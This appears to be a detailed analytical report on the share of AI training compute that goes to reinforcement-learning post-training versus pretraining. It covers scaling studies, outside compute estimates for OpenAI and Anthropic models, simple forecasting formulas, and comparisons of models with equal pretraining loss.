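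*RLP* (2025) makes RL part of pretraining. The model writes some reasoning before predicting the next token of an ordinary document, and the reward is based on how much the reasoning improves the prediction, so no program or human has to check an answer. The method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on eight mathematics and science benchmarks by 19%. If developers adopt such methods widely, the split between pretraining and RL will become harder to define, because the same compute will belong to both.

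### Meta's study of the RL ceiling

The chess experiments are broad but very small. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at Meta that kept pretraining fixed and studied RL at a much larger scale. The project used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model trained to solve mathematics problems. One run took 100,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek also used 100,000 GPU-hours, on slower chips, for the RL of R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model. Khatri and colleagues estimate that this was 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute.

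They described progress with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the success rate on problems held back from training, R₀ is the rate before RL, and C is the compute spent on RL. A is the ceiling, the rate the model would approach with unlimited RL. C_mid is the compute at which RL has produced half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B at 2, close to the value for the team's final recipe, ScaleRL, the model reaches 90% of the gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times, after which more RL can add only the remaining 1%.

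The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, and it closely predicted the remaining 50,000.

Some choices raised the ceiling. Calculating the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, because the generating and training software then computed more similar probabilities for each token. A different loss function, the formula that turns rewards into weight updates, also raised it considerably. Larger batches and a larger model raised it too. Increasing the limit on generation length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the ceiling.

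Other choices mainly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. For example, letting the generating chips continue while the training chips update the model cuts idle time. How the team averaged the loss and rescaled the rewards also had little effect on the ceiling. The distinction isn't strict, because a change that matters a great deal in a weak recipe can matter very little in a good one. When the team removed one component at a time from ScaleRL, most versions ended at about the same ceiling, including the one without the 32-bit fix.

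The study can't identify the best split because it didn't vary pretraining systematically. But Llama 4 Scout, a larger model with 17 billion active parameters, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. This fits the chess finding that a better starting model gets more from RL, and it suggests that a developer near the RL ceiling should put additional compute into a better base model.

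However, a developer may not know that it is near the ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale to RL runs, and both matched the observed results. A developer therefore can't tell from short runs whether progress will continue steadily or is about to stop.

How a developer divides compute within RL also matters, because a developer that divides it badly will need to spend a larger share of its compute on RL to get an equally capable model. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that the best number of rollouts per problem rises with the compute budget and then levels off. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) holds the RL budget roughly fixed while varying model size, rollouts, updates and the quality of feedback.

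### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) that RL had seemed to need little compute only because developers started with so little of it. His argument begins with OpenAI's o1 chart, whose second panel plots AIME accuracy against inference compute. A later version of the chart labels the compute axes of both panels in relative units, and each axis covers about a hundredfold increase.

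A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the model's accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is half as steep, so the same gain needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute. By this estimate, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times more RL compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 agrees fairly well, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

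Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each numbered generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Two earlier estimates, one from board games, suggest that matching such a jump takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, matching the jump would take 1,000,000 times more RL compute. This figure is much less reliable than the 10,000 figure because it combines two rough estimates.

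Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), also by Ord, offers an explanation based on information. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In pretraining, a model can learn about 3 bits from each token. In RL on a pass-or-fail task, it learns at most 1 bit from the whole attempt. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token if the attempt takes 10,000 tokens, and at most a millionth of a bit per token if it takes a million.

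Ord cautioned that the figures in this argument are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that partial credit could supply more than 1 bit per attempt. He added that some bits are more valuable than others. For example, knowing whether a proof worked is worth more than knowing the exact wording of a careless internet comment. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) supports this last point. It accepts that RL supplies little useful information, but argues that the reward separates that information cleanly from the noise, whereas supervised fine-tuning makes the model absorb many details irrelevant to the task.

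The information argument is therefore poor evidence for any particular estimate of how much RL compute matches a given amount of pretraining compute. It may be better evidence for Ord's other suggestion, that RL greatly improves models on the tasks they are trained on but helps less on others. If so, a developer that wants broad improvement would have a reason to keep spending on pretraining.

### Epoch AI's reply

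Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that using more inference often seems more efficient than adding RL for tasks that a model can already solve with more inference. It also accepts that RL helps largely by enabling models to make good use of longer outputs. It disputes the 10,000-fold figure and the idea that high inference costs will last.

The 10,000-fold figure rests on slopes read from a few points on a company's charts, and it is very sensitive to them. If better methods doubled the slope of OpenAI's RL line, the same gain would take 100 times more RL compute, the same multiple as for inference. The slope does depend on the training method. In Meta's study, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's, though that comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it doesn't transfer directly. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason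 to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the training cost.

Epoch AI estimates that the inference cost of reaching a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months. The trend may look faster than it is, because distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

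This second point is about what users pay, but it also affects training, because RL generates its rollouts by inference. If models learn to solve problems with fewer tokens, each rollout takes fewer FLOP.

The objection to the 10,000-fold figure is convincing, but Ord's point about the small starting base depends only on arithmetic, so it holds even if the figure is wrong.

### What the returns imply for the share

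Each step in the table increases RL compute tenfold while pretraining compute stays fixed. Ord estimates that each step improves performance about as much as letting the model use three times as many tokens.

| RL compute, relative to pretraining | RL share of training | Total training compute, relative to pretraining | Increase in the total from the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.01 | – |
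| 10% | 9% | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 100% | 50% | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 1,000% | 91% | 11 | 5.5-fold |

The step from 1% to 10% adds very little to total compute, so a developer should take it even if RL scales as badly as Ord says. The last step takes a great deal more compute for the same gain. Poor returns could therefore stop RL's share from rising much beyond half, because a developer would do better to put the compute into pretraining or inference. But if a developer needs an ability that only RL provides, such as working reliably through a long programming task, poor returns could instead raise RL's share, because the developer would need more RL to get that ability.

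Good returns from RL have an equally ambiguous effect on its share of compute. Suppose a developer uses 10% as much compute for RL as for pretraining and wants a gain equivalent to three times as many tokens. At Ord's exchange rate, it needs ten times more RL, which raises RL's share from 9% to 50%. If the slope is twice as steep, it needs only about 3.2 times more RL, and the share rises to 24%. But the developer may also pursue larger gains when they take less compute, which would push RL's share back up.

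DeepSeek's stated post-training budget, a little over 10% of pretraining, is still in the part of the table where scaling up RL adds little to total compute. Both Ord and Epoch AI would expect more RL to keep improving the model at that level, as DeepSeek reports it did. They disagree about what happens as RL compute approaches and exceeds pretraining compute. Among developers that pretrain their own models, only xAI has publicly suggested that it reached that range.

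## Outside estimates and forecasts of the post-training share

OpenAI hasn't published how much of its training compute goes into RL, so outsiders have to estimate it, and their estimates are very uncertain. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, Epoch AI's range for RL works out to between 9% and 67% of the training compute. Forecasts are even less certain because they also need growth rates for RL and pretraining, which nobody outside the labs can measure directly.

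### How outsiders estimate the total

Outside estimates usually start with a model's total training compute. Epoch AI keeps a list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP and uses different methods depending on what a company has revealed. Its estimate for xAI's Grok-2, which it labels high-precision, is 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the training time, the available hardware and the company's public statements. Epoch inferred a figure of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from benchmark scores and labels it low-precision.

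Working backwards from a model's scores is one of the main ways to estimate its training compute, but the growth of post-training has made it unreliable. The method assumes that a given score takes a roughly known amount of training compute, but reasoning models owe part of their scores to the extra inference they use when answering. Epoch AI therefore gives no figure for OpenAI's o1 and marks its entry as speculative.

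Even with a good estimate of total training compute, an outsider needs separate estimates for pretraining and RL to work out the post-training share. The RL estimate is usually much weaker, because outsiders can't guess the amount of RL from a model's size or price.

### Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used between 10% and 200% as much compute for GPT-5's RL as for its pretraining. Epoch's median estimate of GPT-5's total training compute was about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The low end of the RL range is close to the ratio that DeepSeek later reported for V3.2. The high end is twice the 100% that xAI's phrase "at pretraining scale" would literally mean.

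If, in round numbers, GPT-5 had 100 billion active parameters and OpenAI pretrained it on 50 trillion tokens, the 6N rule gives 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining.

| RL compute, relative to pretraining | RL FLOP | Total FLOP | RL share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9% |
| 67% | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 40% |
| 200% | 6 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 67% |

The total in the middle row matches Epoch AI's median, but that doesn't make the 40% share Epoch AI's estimate, because a larger model with less RL could have the same total.

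Epoch AI also concluded that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. That conclusion depends on the figure for GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI has used two. Its comparison of the two models put GPT-4.5 above 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than any total in the table. Its list of large models has a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that lower figure is right, GPT-5 would have taken more compute than GPT-4.5 if GPT-5's RL compute was near the top of the range.

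### Why OpenAI would train with less

Epoch AI explained the drop by comparing the returns to each kind of training. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. For a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, tripling pretraining costs another $400 million, while tripling post-training costs another $4 million.

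Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods also let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. A developer that still spent $2 million on post-training could then spend $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, which would raise post-training's share of spending from 1% to 9%. Smaller base models may therefore explain part of the rise in the post-training share around 2025.

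This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute. OpenAI could also have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but according to Epoch AI, it lacked the time. Scaling up post-training takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. It also takes good training tasks, which people have to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model was also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI was unsure how much that mattered, because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

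The argument is plausible, and it fits DeepSeek's complaint that open developers had spent too little on post-training. But it's an outsider's inference about a company's motives, and the estimate of a tenfold saving is based on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

### What happened with GPT-6

In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that the fall in training compute would be temporary, and that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that once post-training was no longer a small part of training compute, OpenAI would have to increase the total again to keep scaling post-training up. It expected new data centers, including the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, to supply the chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* similarly described a pause in pretraining growth while companies waited for data centers and pursued gains elsewhere that took less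 compute.

The prediction about total compute was almost certainly right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said it came from the company's largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Texas site, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* identifies the GPUs as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and reports plans to bring 400,000 online next.

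OpenAI gave no FLOP figure, but the hardware method gives a rough one. Each of these chips can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. At 30% of that speed, 100,000 of them pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 15 days, and at 10%, which is more typical for RL, they take 46 days. Frontier training runs usually last months, so GPT-6 Astra very probably exceeded even the higher figure for GPT-4.5.

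None of this shows how compute was split between pretraining and post-training, so either stage could account for most of the increase. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits large investments in pretraining, RL and alignment together. Epoch AI's forecast is therefore confirmed for total compute, but its reason, that RL had become too large to scale cheaply, is still untested.

### How far outside estimates can be wrong

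A recent disclosure from Anthropic provides a rare check on this kind of work. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, had estimated the compute behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models from the chips the company was likely to have had and from the prices it charges. The calculation is short. If a developer trains on k tokens for each active parameter, a model with N active parameters sees kN tokens, and the 6N rule gives:

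C = 6 × N × kN = 6kN²

Nesov's starting assumptions were 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, which give 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

But backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including RL. In a reply, Nesov cut the estimate to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the first figure. Nesov also now thinks that Anthropic trained in a 16-bit format rather than an 8-bit one, and that its chips reach about 40% of their potential when serving users, rather than 60–70%.

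If Nesov's revised guess is right for pretraining, and the whole model stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP, then post-training used at most 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 27% of the total. This bound is only as reliable as the guess, which Nesov chose partly to fit under Anthropic's limit. If pretraining used half as much compute, the same limit would allow a post-training share of up to 63%.

Anthropic's statement doesn't cover all its models. Nesov thinks the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and guesses 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5.0. Still, a careful outsider's estimate of total compute was off by a factor of four. RL compute is harder to estimate, so an estimate of it could easily be further off.

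### Final runs are a small part of research

Even a correct post-training share for a released model would describe only a fraction of the compute its developer uses for R&D. Denain and Wu (2026) measured that fraction at three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Part spent on final training runs |
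|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 to Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each period's spending to the models released a quarter later, estimated the FLOP used for each model, and converted the FLOP to dollars at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. They ran the calculation 50,000 times with different values for price, chip efficiency and unpublished FLOP counts. The OpenAI figure comes from earlier estimates by Epoch AI.

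The error bars are wide. About 40% of MiniMax's training total comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's figure falls to about 12%, with a range of 6% to 24%, but this is too low because the R&D total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's R&D figure leaves out hardware the company owns. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably make up a larger share of FLOP than of spending, which is what these percentages measure. None of these problems looks big enough to make final runs the majority.

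For forecasting, this means that the final run's post-training share carries little weight in the total. Let F be the part of R&D compute that goes to final runs, s the post-training share within those runs, and q the share of the remaining R&D compute that goes to post-training research. Then:

post-training's share of R&D = F × s + (1 − F) × q

OpenAI's F is 9.6%, so if s is 40%, the first term adds less than 4 percentage points to post-training's share of R&D compute. The share depends almost entirely on q, which nobody outside OpenAI knows. It would be 13% if q is 10%, and 67% if q is 70%.

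The two measures can also move in opposite directions. GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, so a forecast based on final runs would have shown a decrease. But Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 once experiments are counted, because the company's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. MiniMax's RL run for M1 cost $534,700, only 0.4% of the company's R&D compute spending for the year.

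Companies that follow the leaders may need less research per model. Denain and Wu suggest that these companies can learn from publications, imitate what works or distil a competitor's model, and so put more of their compute into final training runs. MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to show whether the difference is meaningful.

### A simple forecasting model

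A forecast of the share within final runs needs only a starting point and two growth rates. Let r be RL compute divided by pretraining compute. The RL share is:

share = r / (1 + r)

If RL compute grows by a factor a each year and pretraining compute by a factor b, then r is multiplied by a/b each year. If both grow at the same rate, r stays constant, however fast total compute grows.

If a developer's RL uses 10% as much compute as its pretraining, the ratio of the two, r, is 0.1. If RL compute then grows 10-fold a year and pretraining compute grows 4-fold, r grows 2.5-fold a year.

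| Year | Pretraining | RL | r | RL share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 2 | 16 | 10 | 0.625 | 38% |
| 3 | 64 | 100 | 1.56 | 61% |

If pretraining and post-training compute grow at the same rate, post-training's share stays at 9% however large the models become. Under a law that counts total training compute, the measured total would show the same upward trend whether that share stayed constant or changed, even though the models would be very different.

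The result is sensitive to both inputs. The next table gives the share after three years from four starting points. The first two use DeepSeek's ratio, taking "cost" to mean GPU-hours in the first and FLOP in the second, and the last two come from the reconstruction of GPT-5.

| Starting r | Share at the start | RL and pretraining grow equally | r grows 2.5-fold a year | r halves each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
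| 0.04 | 4% | 4% | 38% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| 0.67 | 40% | 40% | 91% | 8% |
| 2 | 67% | 67% | 97% | 20% |

Misreading DeepSeek's unit shifts the forecast by exactly one year, because 0.04 grows to 0.1 in that time. An error in the growth rates matters far more. The right-hand column is possible even after two years of attention to RL, because r would halve if pretraining compute grew 8-fold in a year and RL compute only 4-fold. That could happen at a developer that moves to a much larger base model.

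### Where the growth rates stop holding

The model has no built-in limit, so any growth rate eventually produces implausible results. Epoch AI cited one estimate that developers could scale up reasoning training 10-fold every four months. At that rate, if RL compute started at 1% of pretraining compute in September 2024 and pretraining compute stayed constant, RL would have equalled pretraining by May 2025 and reached ten times its size by September, or 91% of their combined compute. DeepSeek reported a little over 10% that December. Some leading labs may have been well ahead of DeepSeek, but it's hard to believe any was at 91%.

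Epoch AI expected growth at that pace to last little more than a year, until RL cost about as much as pretraining. In the worked example, RL overtakes pretraining about halfway through the third year. If RL compute then grew only as fast as pretraining compute, its share would level off at 50% instead of reaching 61%. Ord also expected further large increases in RL compute to become impractical soon, though a developer that needs an ability only RL provides might still go past 50%.

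Training compute can grow faster than a company's supply of chips if final runs get a larger share of them. In the worked example, total training compute grows 149-fold in three years. Based on estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's total compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. At that rate, it would grow 70-fold in three years, so the final run would need about twice its previous share of the company's compute. A company that spends a tenth of its R&D compute on final runs could do this by cutting back on experiments, but it would then have fewer good ideas to use in training.

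More chips allow more rollouts in each batch, but saving time is harder because each update to the model follows the one before. Microsoft AI's typical software engineering rollout took 93 minutes, so 1,000 updates that each waited for such a rollout would take 65 days. Letting generation run ahead of training avoids only part of this delay. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, also expects RL to need different infrastructure from pretraining, with new bottlenecks throughout. The supply of tasks has to grow too, since a model learns nothing from tasks it always solves.

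The other growth rate, for pretraining, is no more stable. Pretraining seemed to have stalled in 2025, but *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) both point out that loss figures from OpenAI and Anthropic show base models kept improving in 2026. Better data and methods also lower loss, so these figures don't prove that compute grew. Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, would like to see the losses plotted against training FLOP, which would settle whether it did.

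Pretraining compute appears to be rising too. Nesov expects Anthropic's next and larger base model, whose pretraining the company has put off until January 2027, to take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is five times Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0, so RL compute would also have to grow fivefold to keep its share.

A shortage of text, however, could raise the RL share. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, an earlier post by Nesov, a model that activates one in 32 of its parameters and is trained with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would ideally see 400 trillion tokens. Alibaba and Meta reported pretraining datasets of 36 and 40 trillion tokens for Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout. Developers can repeat such a dataset about five times without much loss, which gives only about 200 trillion tokens. If the shortage slows pretraining while RL keeps generating its own data, the RL share will rise even if RL grows only modestly.

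The best RL share rose much more slowly in the chess experiments than the share did in the worked example. At the pace seen in the chess experiments, a 149-fold increase in compute would raise the best RL share by only about 9 percentage points.

### Published forecasts for 2028 and 2030

Published long-range forecasts mostly concern the size of training runs. In an older study of whether scaling could continue to 2030, Epoch AI estimated how large a run each constraint would allow on its own. Chip production would allow 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and the supply of data 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. These are limits on what companies could do, and Epoch AI used GPT-4 for comparison, a model from the period when pretraining took nearly all the compute. The estimates don't specify how much of a run would be RL, which could be 5% or 60% of a run of 10²⁹ FLOP.

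In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov argues that companies can't keep increasing their spending at the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes an enormous commercial success by then, and that natural text will run short at about the same time. Nesov thinks repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would then take until about 2050. This implies a much lower value of b in the forecasting model after 2029. But slower growth in spending would also slow RL, so the effect on the post-training share is unclear.

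Epoch AI's GPT-6 forecast and Ord's argument extend only a year or so ahead. Both concern the point where RL's growth slows, and neither gives a percentage.

There is no good forecast of the post-training share for 2028 or 2030. For a developer in DeepSeek's position at the end of 2025, the simple model gives a share of 9% at the end of 2028 if the two stages grow at the same rate, and 61% under the faster assumptions. That range is too wide to plan a law around, and it will stay wide until developers publish r for at least two successive models, counted in the same way. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is a start. It proposes that labs report how they allocate compute and includes a snapshot from inside the company, but calculating a growth rate would require a second snapshot.

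### Inference's share of all AI compute

Somewhat more is known about the split between research and serving users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference, after R&D took the larger part the year before. The same formula applies, with r now standing for inference compute divided by R&D compute, which was about 1 in 2025. If inference grew 4-fold a year from there and R&D 3-fold, inference would take 70% of OpenAI's compute by 2028, or 30% if the rates were reversed.

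These growth rates depend on customer demand as well as research. Ord argues that most future gains from reasoning models will require them to write far more tokens per answer, which would increase the cost of serving users by orders of magnitude and raise inference's share of compute. Epoch AI has found that models need fewer tokens each year to reach a given level of performance, which suggests a lower cost per task, but cheaper answers could also lead people to ask for many more of them.

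OpenAI's split can't be generalized to the whole world, because the company used only about 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by another estimate from Epoch AI, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Thousands of other users account for the rest, and many of them run models that someone else trained. Inference could therefore take well over half of the world's AI compute even if OpenAI divides its own evenly.

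A forecast based on workloads could count RL rollouts as inference, while one based on training budgets counts them as RL. Adding the two forecasts would then count those rollouts twice.

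## How much capability post-training adds to the same base model

A stage of training that uses little compute can still add a lot of capability. The best way to measure how much would be to post-train one base model to different degrees and test every version, but the leading labs have published little of that kind for their flagship models. In late 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic released the pretraining loss of their models, going back to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1. A fairly good substitute is therefore to compare two models with nearly the same loss. They came out of pretraining about equally good at predicting text, so if one can do far more than the other, most of the difference must come from later training and from how people run the model.

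### Models with the same pretraining loss

To measure loss, a developer runs the base model on text it has not seen and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Raschka describes the calculation, which takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities. A loss of 0.904 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%. As Kaplan points out, loss doesn't depend on RL, because it describes the model at the end of pretraining.

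OpenAI's figures come from its chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published them alongside a proposal that labs agree on limits to loss. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with Anthropic's losses and with capability scores for both companies' models. The scores are on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. ECI assumes that a model's score on any benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

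score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. If a were 0.1 (an invented value), a model that scored 50% on a benchmark would score 82% after gaining 15 points of capability.

The first two columns of figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. The last column has the public scores from Epoch AI. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is a common nickname for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

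| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128–130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

Scores for OpenAI's models rose 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, while loss fell by 0.002. Scores for Anthropic's models rose 10.5 points across three versions of Sonnet, with almost no change in loss. Public scores show the same pattern, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of tests.

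Other OpenAI models give a rough idea of how many points a 0.002 drop in loss could add. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its score is 10 points higher, or 3.6 points for each 0.01 of loss. GPT-6.2 Astra, with a loss of 0.761 and an AECI of 176.4, scored 27 points higher than o3, or 1.9 points for each 0.01. Post-training also changed between the models in each pair, so both rates may well overstate the effect of pretraining. Even at the higher rate, a drop of 0.002 would explain less than one of the 22 points.

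GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. OpenAI never released a version of GPT-4.5 with o3's kind of reasoning training, so this comparison doesn't show that a better base model is worth less than RL. Such a version might have beaten o3, because better starting models gained more from RL in the chess experiments and in Meta's study. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's interpretation that loss tends to set a floor under a model's capabilities but no ceiling.

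The gaps are smaller among Anthropic's newer models. An unreleased model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8, while the released Fable 5.2 had a loss of 0.237 and scored 179.4. Opus 5.5 also beat the unreleased model by 1.6 points, despite a higher loss of 0.243. Anthropic may have put less post-training into a model it wasn't going to sell.

DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 on the same base model. On the public index, that version of V3 scores 136.5, the original R1 139.3 and an updated R1 141.7. The 5-point spread is much smaller than OpenAI's, and the error ranges overlap. But DeepSeek had already used R1's outputs to train V3, so the spread understates how much R1's training added.

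### Why one company's loss can't be compared with another's

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's loss of 0.279 and GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 don't show which model predicts better, because each company tests its models on its own text, and some text is easier to predict. OpenAI used code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. According to Faisal, Kaplan also notes that the companies use different units. The same predictions can give very different figures in different units. If a token averages four characters, a loss of 0.904 per token is 0.226 per character.

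Comparisons within one company can also mislead. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for its change of tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which are usually harder to predict. Without a correction, the chart would understate the progress between those two models. This problem doesn't affect the OpenAI models in the table, which all came after the change.

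Base models with equal losses may also differ in capability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. More realistic causes of a mismatch between loss and capability include training on something other than next-token prediction, or ending pretraining with a different schedule for the size of the weight updates. Kaplan lists several changes of this kind that could worsen a model's loss without making the model less capable after RL.

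The capability scores have a similar limitation. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page that summarises an Anthropic model card, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic, and few results link them to the public ones. AECI and ECI agree closely on the older models in the table but diverge on newer ones. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 174.6 on AECI and 164 on ECI, the public index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra slightly ahead on ECI, at 166. Anthropic also tested Claude models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's models at the settings available to customers. Comparisons between models from the same company are therefore much more reliable than rankings of Claude against GPT.

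### What else could have raised the scores

The same-loss comparisons are good evidence that the gains came after ordinary pretraining, but weaker evidence that RL produced them, because four other things could have changed from one model to the next.

OpenAI measures loss on code, so continued pretraining on another trillion tokens of mathematics or chemistry could improve a model considerably but barely change the measured loss. If a company measures the loss before this extra training, the result would not reflect the improvement at all.

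Better data is a related problem. A developer can collect better demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, or RL tasks that happen to resemble the benchmarks. Either would raise the index with hardly any more compute, though the RL tasks might help users very little.

In distillation, some of the student model's improvement comes from the teacher's pretraining, which the student's loss doesn't reflect.

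The largest confounder is probably answer length. Epoch AI tested o1 and o3 at their "high" setting and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to 64,000 tokens to think, while GPT-4o and the earlier Sonnets answer without reasoning separately first. Claude 3.6 therefore offers a fairer comparison with Claude 3.5, and it scored only 2.9 points higher on AECI. Claude 3.7, which introduced extended reasoning, scored 7.6 points higher than 3.6. We can't simply subtract the effect of longer answers, though, because RL is largely what taught the models to use them well.

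No company has published the RL compute for any of the seven models in the table, so the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 can't be converted into points per FLOP.

### The speed-up of 2024

If post-training added this much, progress should have sped up when developers began to use much more of it. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index rose almost twice as fast in the last two years of its data as in the two years before, with the faster growth starting in April 2024. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, maintains a second measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in about half of its attempts. Epoch AI found that growth in this measure sped up by 40% in October 2024.

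Epoch AI says only that the speed-up roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. The fitted date for the speed-up, April 2024, is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Such dates are imprecise, so this one doesn't rule out or confirm that reasoning models were the cause. The two measures also aren't fully independent, because labs train their models to do well on the kinds of task that both include.

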